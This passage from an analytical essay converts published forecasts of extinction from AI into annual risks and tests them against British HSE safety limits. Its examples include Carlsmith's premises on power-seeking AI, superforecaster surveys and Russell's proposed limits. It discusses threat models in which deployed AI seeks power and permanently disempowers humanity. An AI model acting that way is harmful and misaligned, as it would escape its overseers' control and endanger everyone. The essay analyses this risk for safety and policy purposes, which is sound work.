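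Much of a 5% chance of flooding over 50 years could fall in a single year, so Rootzén and Katz also offer a measure that caps the risk in the worst year. To keep the risk below one in a thousand in every year from 2015 to 2064, the dike has to withstand 12.0 metres. An annual risk of one in a thousand also adds up to about 5% over 50 years, but the cap is stricter than the 5% standard because it has to hold even in 2064, when flooding is most likely.

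Engineers still use the whole-life approach. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) applies it to wind farms off the French coast. A turbine with a constant 1% chance of failure per year has a 74% chance of surviving 30 years. When the yearly risk varies, engineers using this method choose a design with the same chance of surviving 30 years. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) cautions that a whole-life probability complements the annual probability but does not replace it.

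For AI, the same risk can be within the limit on one measure and over it on the other. The break-even probability of 0.74% for the period to the end of 2100 is a whole-life version of the upper limit. A 0.5% chance of extinction in 2035, with no risk in other years, would be below that limit but 50 times higher than a cap of one in ten thousand on the worst year.

### Choosing the averaging period

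The table compares four possible periods for a one-off risk of extinction in 2035. The ten-year period represents a development programme that includes 2035, and the 40-year period is Bostrom's estimate of average remaining life expectancy. Figures in brackets are multiples of the upper limit.

| Averaging period | 1% risk in 2035 | 0.3% risk in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| The peak year | 1 in 100 (100) | 1 in 333 (30) |
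| The activity, 10 years | 1 in 1,000 (10) | 1 in 3,300 (3) |
| A remaining lifetime, 40 years | 1 in 4,000 (2.5) | 1 in 13,300 (0.75) |
| A century | 1 in 10,000 (1) | 1 in 33,300 (0.3) |

With a 0.3% risk, the choice of period decides which side of the limit the result falls on.

The peak year is the best measure if the question is whether people are ever exposed to more risk than the limit allows. HSE states its limits per year, so a low risk in 2090 does not offset a high risk in 2035. However, nobody knows which year will be the peak. Forecasters can only spread the risk over the years when AI might arrive, so the more uncertain they are about the date, the lower the peak they will report for the same cumulative risk.

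Averaging over the duration of the activity follows HSE's treatment of radiation and assigns the risk to the period when somebody could prevent it. An operator can't lower the annual figure by adding safe years after the work ends. But the start and end of AI development are debatable. Counting from the first neural networks would add decades of harmless research to the average, while counting only the final training run of a dangerous system might leave a few months to average over.

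A lifetime is the natural period for a person who wants to know their total chance of dying from AI, and American regulators already use it for cancer risks from hazardous waste. But averaging a one-off risk over the years a person has left gives older people a higher annual figure for the same risk. If two people both face a 1% risk in 2035, the annual average is one in 2,000 for the person with 20 years left and one in 7,000 for the person with 70 years left.

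A 100-year horizon suits comparisons between AI and state risks such as asteroids, and many forecasters give their estimates over that period. It also requires the least information, because a single cumulative probability is enough. However, hardly anyone alive today will be exposed for the whole century, and this horizon can dilute the annual risk the most.

Even so, a century-long average can show that a risk is too high. If the average annual risk exceeds the upper limit, the risk in at least one year must exceed it too. Ord's 10% over 100 years averages one in 950 a year, so if the catastrophe would kill everyone, at least one year in that century carries that much risk or more, however unevenly the risk is spread. But an average below the limit doesn't show that every year is below it. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% averages one in 20,500 a year, yet a single year could still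 carry nearly 40 times the upper limit if almost all of the 0.38% fell in that year.

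## How conditioning changes the result

A *conditional probability* is the chance of an event if something else is true. The chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 is usually smaller than the chance that it does so if somebody builds superhuman AI by 2070, but people quote both as "the risk from AI".

If C is the catastrophe and A is the condition, the two are linked by

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

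The second product is the remainder, the risk from cases where the condition fails. If A is the arrival of superhuman AI by 2070, the remainder covers later arrival and disasters from weaker AI. When the remainder is small, the unconditional probability is roughly the conditional probability multiplied by the probability of the condition.

### Conditions in published forecasts

People who repeat an estimate tend to leave out its conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The researchers were assuming that somebody develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. Field appears to describe the same result, saying that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, but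 does not mention the assumption.

Other conditions concern what people do about the danger. Williams's 70% was conditional on no regulation or slowdown. Wiblin, who interviewed Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic in July 2025, summarizes Karnofsky's view as roughly a 50-50 chance that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. That forecast is for a world without better safeguards, so Karnofsky's overall odds of a good outcome should be at least as high.

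*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has to convert in the opposite direction. It models whether states would keep to an agreement on AI, so it needs the probability of catastrophe if they do not coordinate. That probability is presumably higher than survey estimates, which already allow for the possibility that states will coordinate.

A condition can also exclude competing dangers. Thirteen members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, "barring" an earlier catastrophe. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (the XPT) gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe. The condition explains very little of this gap, because an earlier catastrophe would have to be more than 90% likely to account for all of it. The two groups were forecasting different events, but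 they also seem to disagree about AI.

### When the condition decides the side of the limit

After the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the same 78 people gave a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 without that condition. Over the period from 2022 to the end of 2100, the conditional figure converts to an annual risk of one in 7,800, which is 1.3 times HSE's upper limit. The unconditional figure converts to one in 35,000 per year, less than a third of the limit.

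According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster in this survey saw a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The formula then gives

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × P(C given not A)

The first product is 0.13%, which leaves 0.095% for the remainder. The implied risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070 is about 0.11%. If these forecasters raised their probability of AGI from 13% to 75% and changed nothing else, their unconditional risk would reach the upper limit. News about the pace of AI progress can therefore move an unconditional forecast across the limit.

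The conditional question did not name a cause of extinction, so some of the rise from 0.225% to 1% may come from counting other causes rather than from assuming AGI. Among all the tournament's superforecasters, the unconditional median for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 was also 1%.

For the domain experts, the condition raised the median from 2% to 6%. Both are above the upper limit, at 2.6 and 7.9 times.

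The chance that the condition is met depends heavily on how it is defined. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms society as profoundly. It defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger than in any previous year. Superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In the tournament itself, they had given a 50% chance that a system would pass four tests by 2060, including a two-hour Turing test and a classic Atari game.

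These probabilities are also several years old. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. If a forecaster has since become more confident that AGI will arrive by 2070, their unconditional forecast should now be closer to their conditional one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate built from conditional probabilities comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the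 earlier ones are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Someone who already accepts the first premise can drop the 0.65 and multiply the other five probabilities, which gives 7.9%. Accepting the second premise as well gives 9.9%, and so on. The table shows each result as an annual risk over the 49.7 years from April 2021 to the end of 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance of catastrophe for someone who accepts this premise and those above it | Annualised risk | Multiple of the upper limit |
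|---|---|---|---|---|
| None accepted | – | 5.1% | 1 in 940 | 11 |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 7.9% | 1 in 600 | 17 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 9.9% | 1 in 480 | 21 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | 1 in 180 | 57 |
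| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 38% | 1 in 104 | 96 |
| 5. They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 1 in 17 | 585 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | None | None |

The young British man used the 7.9% in the second row to compare his risk from AI with his other risks of death. The annual risk rises most at premises 3 and 5, which Carlsmith considered the least likely. Two people who disagree only about whether safe AI is hard to build could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of several.

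The later rows understate the annual risk because they spread the probability over the full horizon. If such systems became feasible only at the end of 2050, the 9.9% would apply to the remaining 20 years, an annual risk of one in 193.

Carlsmith's sixth premise concerns humanity's future, not deaths, so a calculation of individual risk has to replace it with the share of people killed. The first five premises give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment. If half of people die in that case, as Redwood Research guessed for an AI takeover, each person's risk is 2.7%. That is one in 1,800 per year, or 5.5 times the upper limit.

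Carlsmith called these numbers unstable and subjective. With low and high values for the six premises, the product of their probabilities ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also considered the product a lower bound, because AI could seize power in ways that do not fit all six premises, and he would have added a percentage point or two for the remaining scenarios.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, which is at least one in 460 per year. He gave no new probabilities for the premises, so it is unclear which had changed. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he called the chance that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's entire future "double-digit". He added that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. This estimate has no deadline, so it cannot replace the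 5% in the table.

### When multiplying goes wrong

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the probabilities of the premises can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier premises as given. If a forecaster instead judges several later premises given only the same starting condition, the product is correct only if those premises are independent given that condition.

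People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have failed repeatedly, which should raise the probability of the next failure. Forecasters who don't adjust enough for this will get an overall probability that is too low. Many forecasters are also reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower that overall probability.

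Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their medians from May 2023 as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. The product of their medians is 0.2%, but when they estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1%.

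Over the 47.6 years to the end of 2070, the direct estimate converts to an annual risk of one in 4,700, about twice the upper limit. The product converts to one in 23,000, less than half the limit. The same people's answers about the same catastrophe therefore fall on both sides of the limit. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products.

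Carlsmith tried to check his estimate for this bias by reducing the six premises to three. He again got about 5%, but he said he had grown used to the longer version, so this is a weak test. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide steps that all need to go wrong.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI: the science proves too difficult, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us. They judge each one assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each had a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If powerful AI already existed, the first two would have failed, and the risk would be 0.5², or 25%.

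### Which figure to compare with a limit

A prospective nuclear operator writes a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the plant will be safe enough. In it, the operator assumes that the plant runs with its planned safeguards in place. Suppose a proposed reactor would expose a neighbour to an annual risk of one in 5,000, twice the upper limit, and has a 40% chance of ever being finished. Multiplying the two gives one in 12,500, which is within the limit. No regulator would approve the design on that basis, because a reactor would then look safer the less likely it was to be finished.

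By the same reasoning, a regulator deciding whether a company may build superhuman AI should assume that the company succeeds, because the chance that the science proves too difficult is not a safety measure. On Carlsmith's figures, this means treating the first two premises as true and using 9.9% instead of 5.1%. The regulator should not also assume the third premise, because the safety case has to establish whether developers can make such a system safe.

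The reactor analogy also rules out some conditions that make the risk look higher. A forecast for "unimpeded" development, or for a world with no new safeguards, resembles an assessment of a reactor with its protective systems switched off. Engineers study such cases but do not treat the results as the plant's normal risk. The planned safeguards for AI are harder to identify than those for a reactor. Carlsmith thinks no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe.

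A person who wants to know their own chance of dying needs the unconditional figure. HSE's comparisons with everyday life also use unconditional figures. For example, the average risk of dying in traffic accounts for people who rarely travel. Someone deciding how much to save for old age should likewise count the futures in which nobody builds dangerous AI, or in which governments stop it in time.

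The unconditional risk is a poor guide for governments when it already includes a forecast of what they will do. Suppose forecasters see an 80% chance that governments regulate AI strictly, leaving a 0.1% risk of extinction by 2100, and a 20% chance that they do not, leaving a 3% risk. The unconditional risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 3%, or 0.68%, just under the 0.74% that corresponds to the upper limit, counting from the end of 2026. It is this low only because the forecasters expect strict regulation to be likely. If governments conclude from it that they need not regulate strictly, the risk becomes 3%, about four times the limit.

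Conditioning on the AI being built can overstate how much safer people would be if one company stopped, because a rival might build an equally dangerous system a year later. Carlsmith considers this possibility the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence now, although he would prefer coordination that stops everyone. The argument is weaker for a government that can regulate all the companies under its authority, because it then applies only to developers abroad.

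### Updating on survival

As time passes, every forecast for a hazard that could kill everyone becomes conditional on humanity having survived so far. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the annual risk of catastrophe is 2% and a 50% chance that it is zero. The overall risk in the first year is half of 2%, or 1%.

A safe year is slightly more likely in the harmless world, so each one shifts the forecaster's belief towards it. After n safe years, the chance of being in the dangerous world is

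0.98^n / (0.98^n + 1)

and the risk in the next year is 2% of that.

| Safe years so far | Chance of being in the dangerous world | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.23% |

The total risk over the first 100 years is half of 1 − 0.98^100, or 43%. The constant-risk formula converts this to 0.57% per year, which is too low for about the first 46 years and too high afterwards. The forecaster in 2026 faces a 1% risk that year. The annual risk falls with each safe year, but it would take about 260 safe years to reach the upper limit.

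Safe years are reassuring only if the danger was present during them. If the danger begins only when somebody builds superhuman AI, the years before then provide almost no evidence about whether such AI is safe. Their passing can even raise the annual risk, because the same total risk is spread over fewer remaining years. If Carlsmith had kept his 5.1% estimate and expected none of that risk to fall before 2027, the annual risk would rise from one in 940 to one in 835.

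### How much the wording matters

A condition helps only if respondents take it into account. The tournament's follow-up survey offers some evidence on this, because the same experts answered for both definitions of advanced AI. Their median was 6% if AGI arrives by 2070 and 3% if transformative AI does, though only 23 experts took part. The superforecasters gave 1% for both.

For the Harvard survey of March 2026, Kestin and Soares took a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and added the condition that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered the original question. This is a weaker test of the condition's effect because the two surveys questioned different groups.

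At the event, Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 129 answered anonymously beforehand and 113 afterwards. Among the 89 who answered both times, the mean rose to 56.9% afterwards, so most of the gap with the researchers existed before Soares spoke.

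Several other differences could explain that gap. The audience was self-selected and included few researchers. It answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably, and picked from seven ranges, while the researchers wrote in a number. Kestin and Soares counted the lowest range, "under 5%", as 2.5%, so a person who thought the risk was one in a million would have counted the same as one who thought it was 4%.

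The link formula shows how large the effect of the added clause could be. If people's answer for unimpeded development is 50.5%, their unconditional answer must be at least 50.5% multiplied by the probability they assign to unimpeded development. An unconditional answer as low as 16.2% would require them to put the probability of intervention at 68% or more, and at exactly 68% they would also have to expect intervention to remove the danger completely. Kestin and Soares did not ask how likely intervention was. Measuring the effect of the clause itself would have required giving the original question to a randomly chosen half of the audience.

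## Whether a limit on individual risk suits an event that could kill everyone

Even a forecast with a clear horizon and clear conditions converts only to individual risk, which does not depend on how many other people die. A one in ten thousand annual chance of dying alone in an explosion is the same individual risk as a one in ten thousand annual chance of dying with everyone else. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the same problem at chemical plants, where an accident that harms one person and one that kills over 100 can have equal individual risks.

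HSE derived its limits for people exposed to a single large plant. If 1,000 neighbours each face a risk at the upper limit of one in ten thousand per year, one of them dies every ten years on average. If all 8.2 billion people face the same risk, an average of 820,000 die each year. At the lower limit of one in a million per year, the averages are one death every thousand years among the neighbours and 8,200 deaths a year worldwide.

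These averages are *expected deaths*, the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. At the upper limit, humanity would face a 0.1% risk of extinction over ten years.

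For extinction, a risk at the upper limit means a 99.99% chance each year that AI kills nobody and a 0.01% chance that it kills everybody, so no actual year's death toll would be close to the average. Road accidents in Britain posed about the same individual risk in the early 1990s, but they killed a few people at a time, so the country could count the deaths, study their causes and make the roads safer. A hazard with a 0.01% chance each year of killing everyone in Britain at once would have posed about the same individual risk, with the same expected deaths, but nobody would have been left to learn from it if it had happened.

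An individual risk limit applies to each person however many others are exposed, so engineers need a separate measure for the size of an accident. Dividing the individual limit by the number of people exposed does not replace that measure, and Stanley and colleagues list it among the common mistakes of safety engineers.

### Societal risk and the F-N curve

HSE said in 1992 that individual risk does not adequately measure the total risk from a plant, because the number of people exposed also matters. It gave the example of a supermarket near a hazardous site. Each shopper spends little time there and so has a very small individual risk, but a major accident during opening hours would be a disaster.

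*Societal risk* combines the frequency of accidents with the number of people they kill. The simplest method is to multiply the two, which gives expected deaths per year. But then a yearly accident that kills one person counts the same as an accident that kills 1,000 people once every thousand years. To distinguish them, engineers draw an *F-N curve*, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

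Suppose a plant can have three kinds of accident. One kills one person and has a frequency of 1 in 100 per year, another kills ten people at 1 in 1,000, and the third kills 100 at 1 in 10,000. The frequency of accidents that kill at least one person is the sum of all three, or about 1 in 90 per year. For at least ten deaths it is about 1 in 909, and for at least 100 it is 1 in 10,000. A regulator can plot these frequencies against the number of deaths and draw a limit line on the same chart. The plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any number of deaths.

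HSE proposed one point for such a line in 2001, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE surveyed a cluster of industrial installations to estimate the risk of a major accident among the surrounding population. After the survey led to safety improvements, HSE calculated that an accident with more than 1,500 casualties had a chance of about one in 5,000 per year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

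An official advisory committee later used Canvey Island as a benchmark for transporting dangerous substances by road, rail and sea. It set the limit for a local community at one in 5,000 per year for 500 deaths. HSE's 2001 criterion sets the same frequency for 50 deaths, so a line through that point is ten times as strict, although HSE traces both figures to Canvey Island.

In 1992 HSE also suggested a more general ceiling. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than one in 1,000 per year. From this and the Canvey Island case, HSE inferred that one in 1,000 per year was perhaps the highest risk of a major event that society would tolerate when it had little choice. Society could reasonably demand a lower risk when it had more choice, as with nuclear power.

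That ceiling of one in 1,000 per year does not vary with the number of deaths. An event that kills everyone exposes each person to the full probability of the event, so applying the ceiling to extinction would allow ten times the upper limit on individual risk, which is one in 10,000 per year. HSE was plainly not thinking of extinction. Its nuclear comparison used an accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, and its 1988 edition had concluded that one considerable accident per 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. Extinction at the upper limit on individual risk would be as likely each year as that accident and would kill at least eight million times as many people.

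### Extending the criterion to 8.2 billion deaths

HSE's 2001 document gives only one point, so a limit for larger accidents requires an assumption about the slope of the line. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, uses a slope of −1 on a chart with logarithmic scales. Ten times as many deaths then require a tenth of the frequency:

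F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency, per year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 820 million (a tenth of humanity) | 1 in 82 billion |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 820 billion |

The calculated limit for extinction is roughly one in a trillion per year, which is 82 million times stricter than the upper limit on individual risk. The guide puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower than the extinction limit.

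This figure has little authority. HSE warned that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for risks as different as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Both are much more like a chemical explosion than human extinction is. Even natural risk exceeds the extrapolated limit. Ord's estimate for asteroids, one in a million per century, is 8,200 times that limit.

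The figure also depends heavily on the slope, because the line extends from 50 deaths to 164 million times as many. The transport committee chose a slope of −1 because it gives no extra weight to large accidents beyond the number of people they kill. The limit for extinction would be one in 64 million per year with a slope of −0.5, and about one in 130 billion billion per year with a slope of −2.

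Another problem is that the line gives the whole world the same allowance as one industrial site. Because its slope is −1, the line permits 0.01 expected deaths per year, or one per century, for an accident of any fixed size. If the world were instead divided into 200,000 communities of 41,000 people, each with that allowance, the total would be 2,000 expected deaths per year, which corresponds to an annual extinction probability of one in 4.1 million. The transport committee had a similar difficulty when it multiplied Canvey Island's risk per tonne of dangerous substances by the tonnage for all of Britain. It could not decide whether the result marked an intolerable risk for the country.

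Even for chemical plants, HSE applied the societal line less strictly than the individual limits. Its guide labelled the region above the line "uncomfortably high", but said that the policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators were to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily and make larger improvements when they replaced old plant.

For the limit on extinction to be as lax as HSE's upper limit on individual risk, one in ten thousand per year, the line from HSE's 50-death point would have to be almost flat, with a slope of about −0.04. Each doubling of the death toll would then lower the tolerable frequency by only 2.5%. Anyone who accepts the 50-death point and thinks that the number of deaths matters more than that should want a stricter limit for extinction. A forecast above HSE's upper limit is therefore too high even by a lenient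 standard, and one just below it might still be far too high.

### Russell's stricter limit

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit for extinction. Whitworth reports his reasoning, from a December 2025 interview, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Russell argues that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of extinction. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

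At these limits, the expected number of deaths worldwide would be between 8 and 82 a year. Russell's looser limit is 10,000 times stricter than HSE's upper limit and 8,200 times less strict than the extrapolation from Canvey Island.

Russell's starting point is stricter than what British regulators have tolerated. The accident rate that HSE thought just tolerable in 1988 works out at one in 200,000 per reactor per year for a programme of 20 reactors. That is 50 times Russell's rate for a meltdown, and HSE's rate is for an accident that kills hundreds of people, while a meltdown can stay inside the reactor building.

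From there, he lowers the frequency by a factor of only 10 to 100, although extinction would kill millions of times as many people as a serious reactor accident. If he had scaled the limit in proportion to deaths, starting from an accident that kills 1,000 people, it would be one in 82 trillion. His factor is therefore a judgement, much like HSE's factor of ten between workers and the public.

Russell has also reached the same number by comparing AI with background risks. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony from December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from "asteroids and so on", and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year. This equals Ord's estimate for asteroids. If "and so on" covers every natural hazard, however, Ord's estimate would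 make the limit one in a million per year, which is 100 times laxer and equal to HSE's lower limit.

Russell's claim that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous depends on an estimate of the present risk, which he does not state in the interview. Multiplying his annual limit of one in 100 million by 100,000 gives one in 1,000 per year, as does multiplying his limit of one in a billion by a million. That annual risk adds up to 9.5% over a century, so his factors fit a forecast of about 10% per century, correctly converted to an annual risk. If he had compared 10% directly with his annual limits, he would have got factors of 10 million to 100 million.

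It is harder to tell whether the conversion is right for the forecasts Russell had in mind. Whitworth places the claim beside p(doom) figures of 10% to 25% from Amodei, Musk and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but none of these figures has a time horizon. The table shows how far the risk would exceed Russell's limits under different readings of the figures.

| Forecast | Annual risk | Multiple of one in 100 million | Multiple of one in a billion |
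|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 100 years | 1 in 950 | 105,000 | 1.05 million |
| 25% over 100 years | 1 in 350 | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10% over 10 years | 1 in 95 | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |
| 25% over 10 years | 1 in 35 | 2.8 million | 28 million |

A month later, the comparison did mix the two periods. Koch, in *Germansplaining*, reports that Russell told a conference in Munich that people might accept an extinction risk of one in 100 million, that some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, and that we are therefore "off by a factor of 10m". That factor is right only if the chief executives meant one in ten *per year*. It is about 95 times too high if they meant per century and about ten times too high if they meant per decade. Koch also gives the tolerated frequency of a meltdown as one in a million per year instead of one in ten million, so some of the difference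 between the two accounts may come from the reporting.

Correcting the error barely helps AI developers. The tournament superforecasters' median forecast implies an annual risk of one in 20,500, which is still about 4,900 times Russell's looser limit. The median for the follow-up project's sceptics implies one in 65,000, about 1,500 times that limit. Every group's median therefore fails Russell's limits, whereas the verdict under HSE's limits depends on which group's forecast is used.

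At a summit in Delhi, Russell called on governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. That would amount to an F-N line for AI, with separate limits for disasters that kill thousands, millions or everyone. Governments would not have to extend a rule for 50 deaths to cover 8.2 billion, but they would have to choose the limits.

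### One hazard, six developers or many models

HSE's upper limit applies to the risk from any single large plant. AI could count as one hazard, or as a separate hazard for each developer or model, and the choice can determine whether a forecast exceeds the limit.

The tournament's domain experts forecast a risk of one in 2,600 per year, which is 3.9 times the upper limit. If six equally dangerous developers share that risk, each is responsible for one in 15,600 per year, which is inside the tolerable region. If each developer releases four equally dangerous models a year, each model accounts for about one in 62,000, although the total danger to the public has not changed.

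When a small risk is split equally among developers, the number needed to bring each share under the limit is just above the multiple by which the forecast exceeds the limit. Four developers are enough for the domain experts' forecast. Ord's 10% over a century would need 11, and Hubinger's 10% over a decade would need at least 106. Splitting the risk can bring each developer's share under the limit for moderate forecasts, but there are too few leading AI companies for this to work for the highest ones.

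HSE's definition of a "single major industrial activity" offers some support for counting by developer. It covers an activity whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. The activity can also extend over a large area, as with a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. By analogy, a company's models would probably count together, since the company controls them all and could otherwise lower its risk figure by releasing the same system in smaller steps.

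HSE knew that assessing one plant at a time can hide the total risk. In 1992 it wrote that any reactor in a programme could be the source of a major accident, so the greater risk from "the whole family of plants" is the one that matters. It noticed the same problem in its planning advice. Over 15 years it had assessed more than 5,000 proposals for building near hazardous sites. Each would have added very little to the national risk, but together they would eventually have added a significant amount.

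All the same, HSE did not set a limit for the whole family of reactors. It thought society could tolerate only so many reactors, but found it difficult or impossible to say how many. Nobody knew how risky future designs would be, competing utilities might propose different ones, and the government would have to decide on stations one at a time. HSE therefore applied its limit on major accidents to each plant. It also left French reactors out of its calculations, although an accident at some of them could have affected southern Britain. It described the risk from them as one that "exists and is accepted".

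Each of these difficulties has a counterpart in AI. Future systems are unfamiliar, companies compete, and a government has no direct authority over developers abroad. A government might therefore have to regulate each developer separately, but it doesn't follow that the public is safe if every developer is under the limit.

Nuclear stations and AI developers differ mainly in who bears the risk. Most people live near at most one nuclear station, and HSE estimated that a station's risk to an average person elsewhere in Britain would be very much lower than the risk to its neighbours. A limit on each station therefore comes close to limiting each person's total risk from nuclear stations. Every AI developer capable of causing extinction exposes the same 8.2 billion people. Six developers, each at the upper limit, would together expose everyone to a risk of about one in 1,700 per year.

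Stanley and colleagues would avoid this by dividing the limit along with the risk. They read HSE's individual limits as maximums for a person's total risk from all hazards, so an engineer assessing one accident scenario has to use a stricter target that leaves room for the others. HSE's 1992 wording is narrower, referring to a single plant. If all six AI developers together have to stay within one in 10,000 per year, each gets a sixth of that, or one in 60,000. A developer responsible for a risk of one in 15,600 per year is then at 3.9 times its share, the same ratio as for the industry as a whole.

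Dividing the risk equally among the six developers also assumes that their individual risks add up, which may be false in a race. Whitworth reports Russell's account of an AI chief executive who believes that no company can pull out, because its rivals would replace it. If one developer stopped and the other five took over its work, the total risk might not fall at all. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own departure would make no difference, and these marginal effects would add up to zero even though the industry creates a risk of one in 2,600. Counting each developer's marginal effect would therefore be even more misleading than dividing the total by six.

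For a member of the public, the natural comparison is between the upper limit and the combined risk from all AI development. A regulator that can act only on individual companies also needs a limit for each company, but those limits have to add up to a total the public can tolerate. A regulator can treat AI as one hazard without banning all of it. Restricting spam filters, for example, would not reduce the total because they add nothing to the risk of extinction.

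### Whether large benefits could justify more risk

The opposite objection is that a limit of one in ten thousand per year may be too strict for a technology as useful as advanced AI. HSE makes a related point about electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more lives by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Such a technology can lower a person's overall risk of death even though it adds a new risk.

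AI might do this on a much larger scale. By Bostrom's figures, about one person in 130 dies each year. If AI-driven medicine prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would lower the average person's annual risk by about one in 1,300. An annual extinction risk of one in 2,600 would cancel only half of that reduction. The world would be better off with AI by either individual risk or expected deaths, even though the extinction risk would be nearly four times the upper limit.

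This calculation treats 8.2 billion simultaneous deaths as equivalent to 8.2 billion separate ones. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and everything people value about humanity continuing apart from their own survival. It also assumes that the benefits can't be obtained without the risk. If developers could deliver most of the medical progress with safer or more specialised systems, or somewhat later, the relevant benefit would be the *extra* lives saved by taking the dangerous route.

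HSE does not permit the trade in any case, since its upper limit applies whatever the benefits. In its guide for chemical sites, HSE says the operator must reduce a risk above the limit almost regardless of cost, and that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to such risks. The rule protects people from having to bear a risk because others would gain from it. Russell similarly complains that AI companies are risking human extinction without asking anyone's permission.

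Below the upper limit, cost-benefit analysis applies again, so the number of people at risk matters again. The guide values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentions a suggestion that operators should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit when the risk is close to the limit. For a worldwide hazard just under one in ten thousand per year, with 820,000 expected deaths, removing the risk is worth about £1.35 trillion a year. An operator might therefore have to spend up to £13.5 trillion a year before the cost became grossly disproportionate. For a plant with 1,000 neighbours at the same individual risk, the equivalent spending ceiling is £1.65 million a year.

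The British value may not suit the whole world, but it does not affect the ratio between the two sums. The boundaries of the tolerable region are the same for a village and for humanity, but the duty to reduce risk within that region grows with the number of people exposed. So if a forecast in the tolerable region is right, almost any effective safety measure would be worth its cost.

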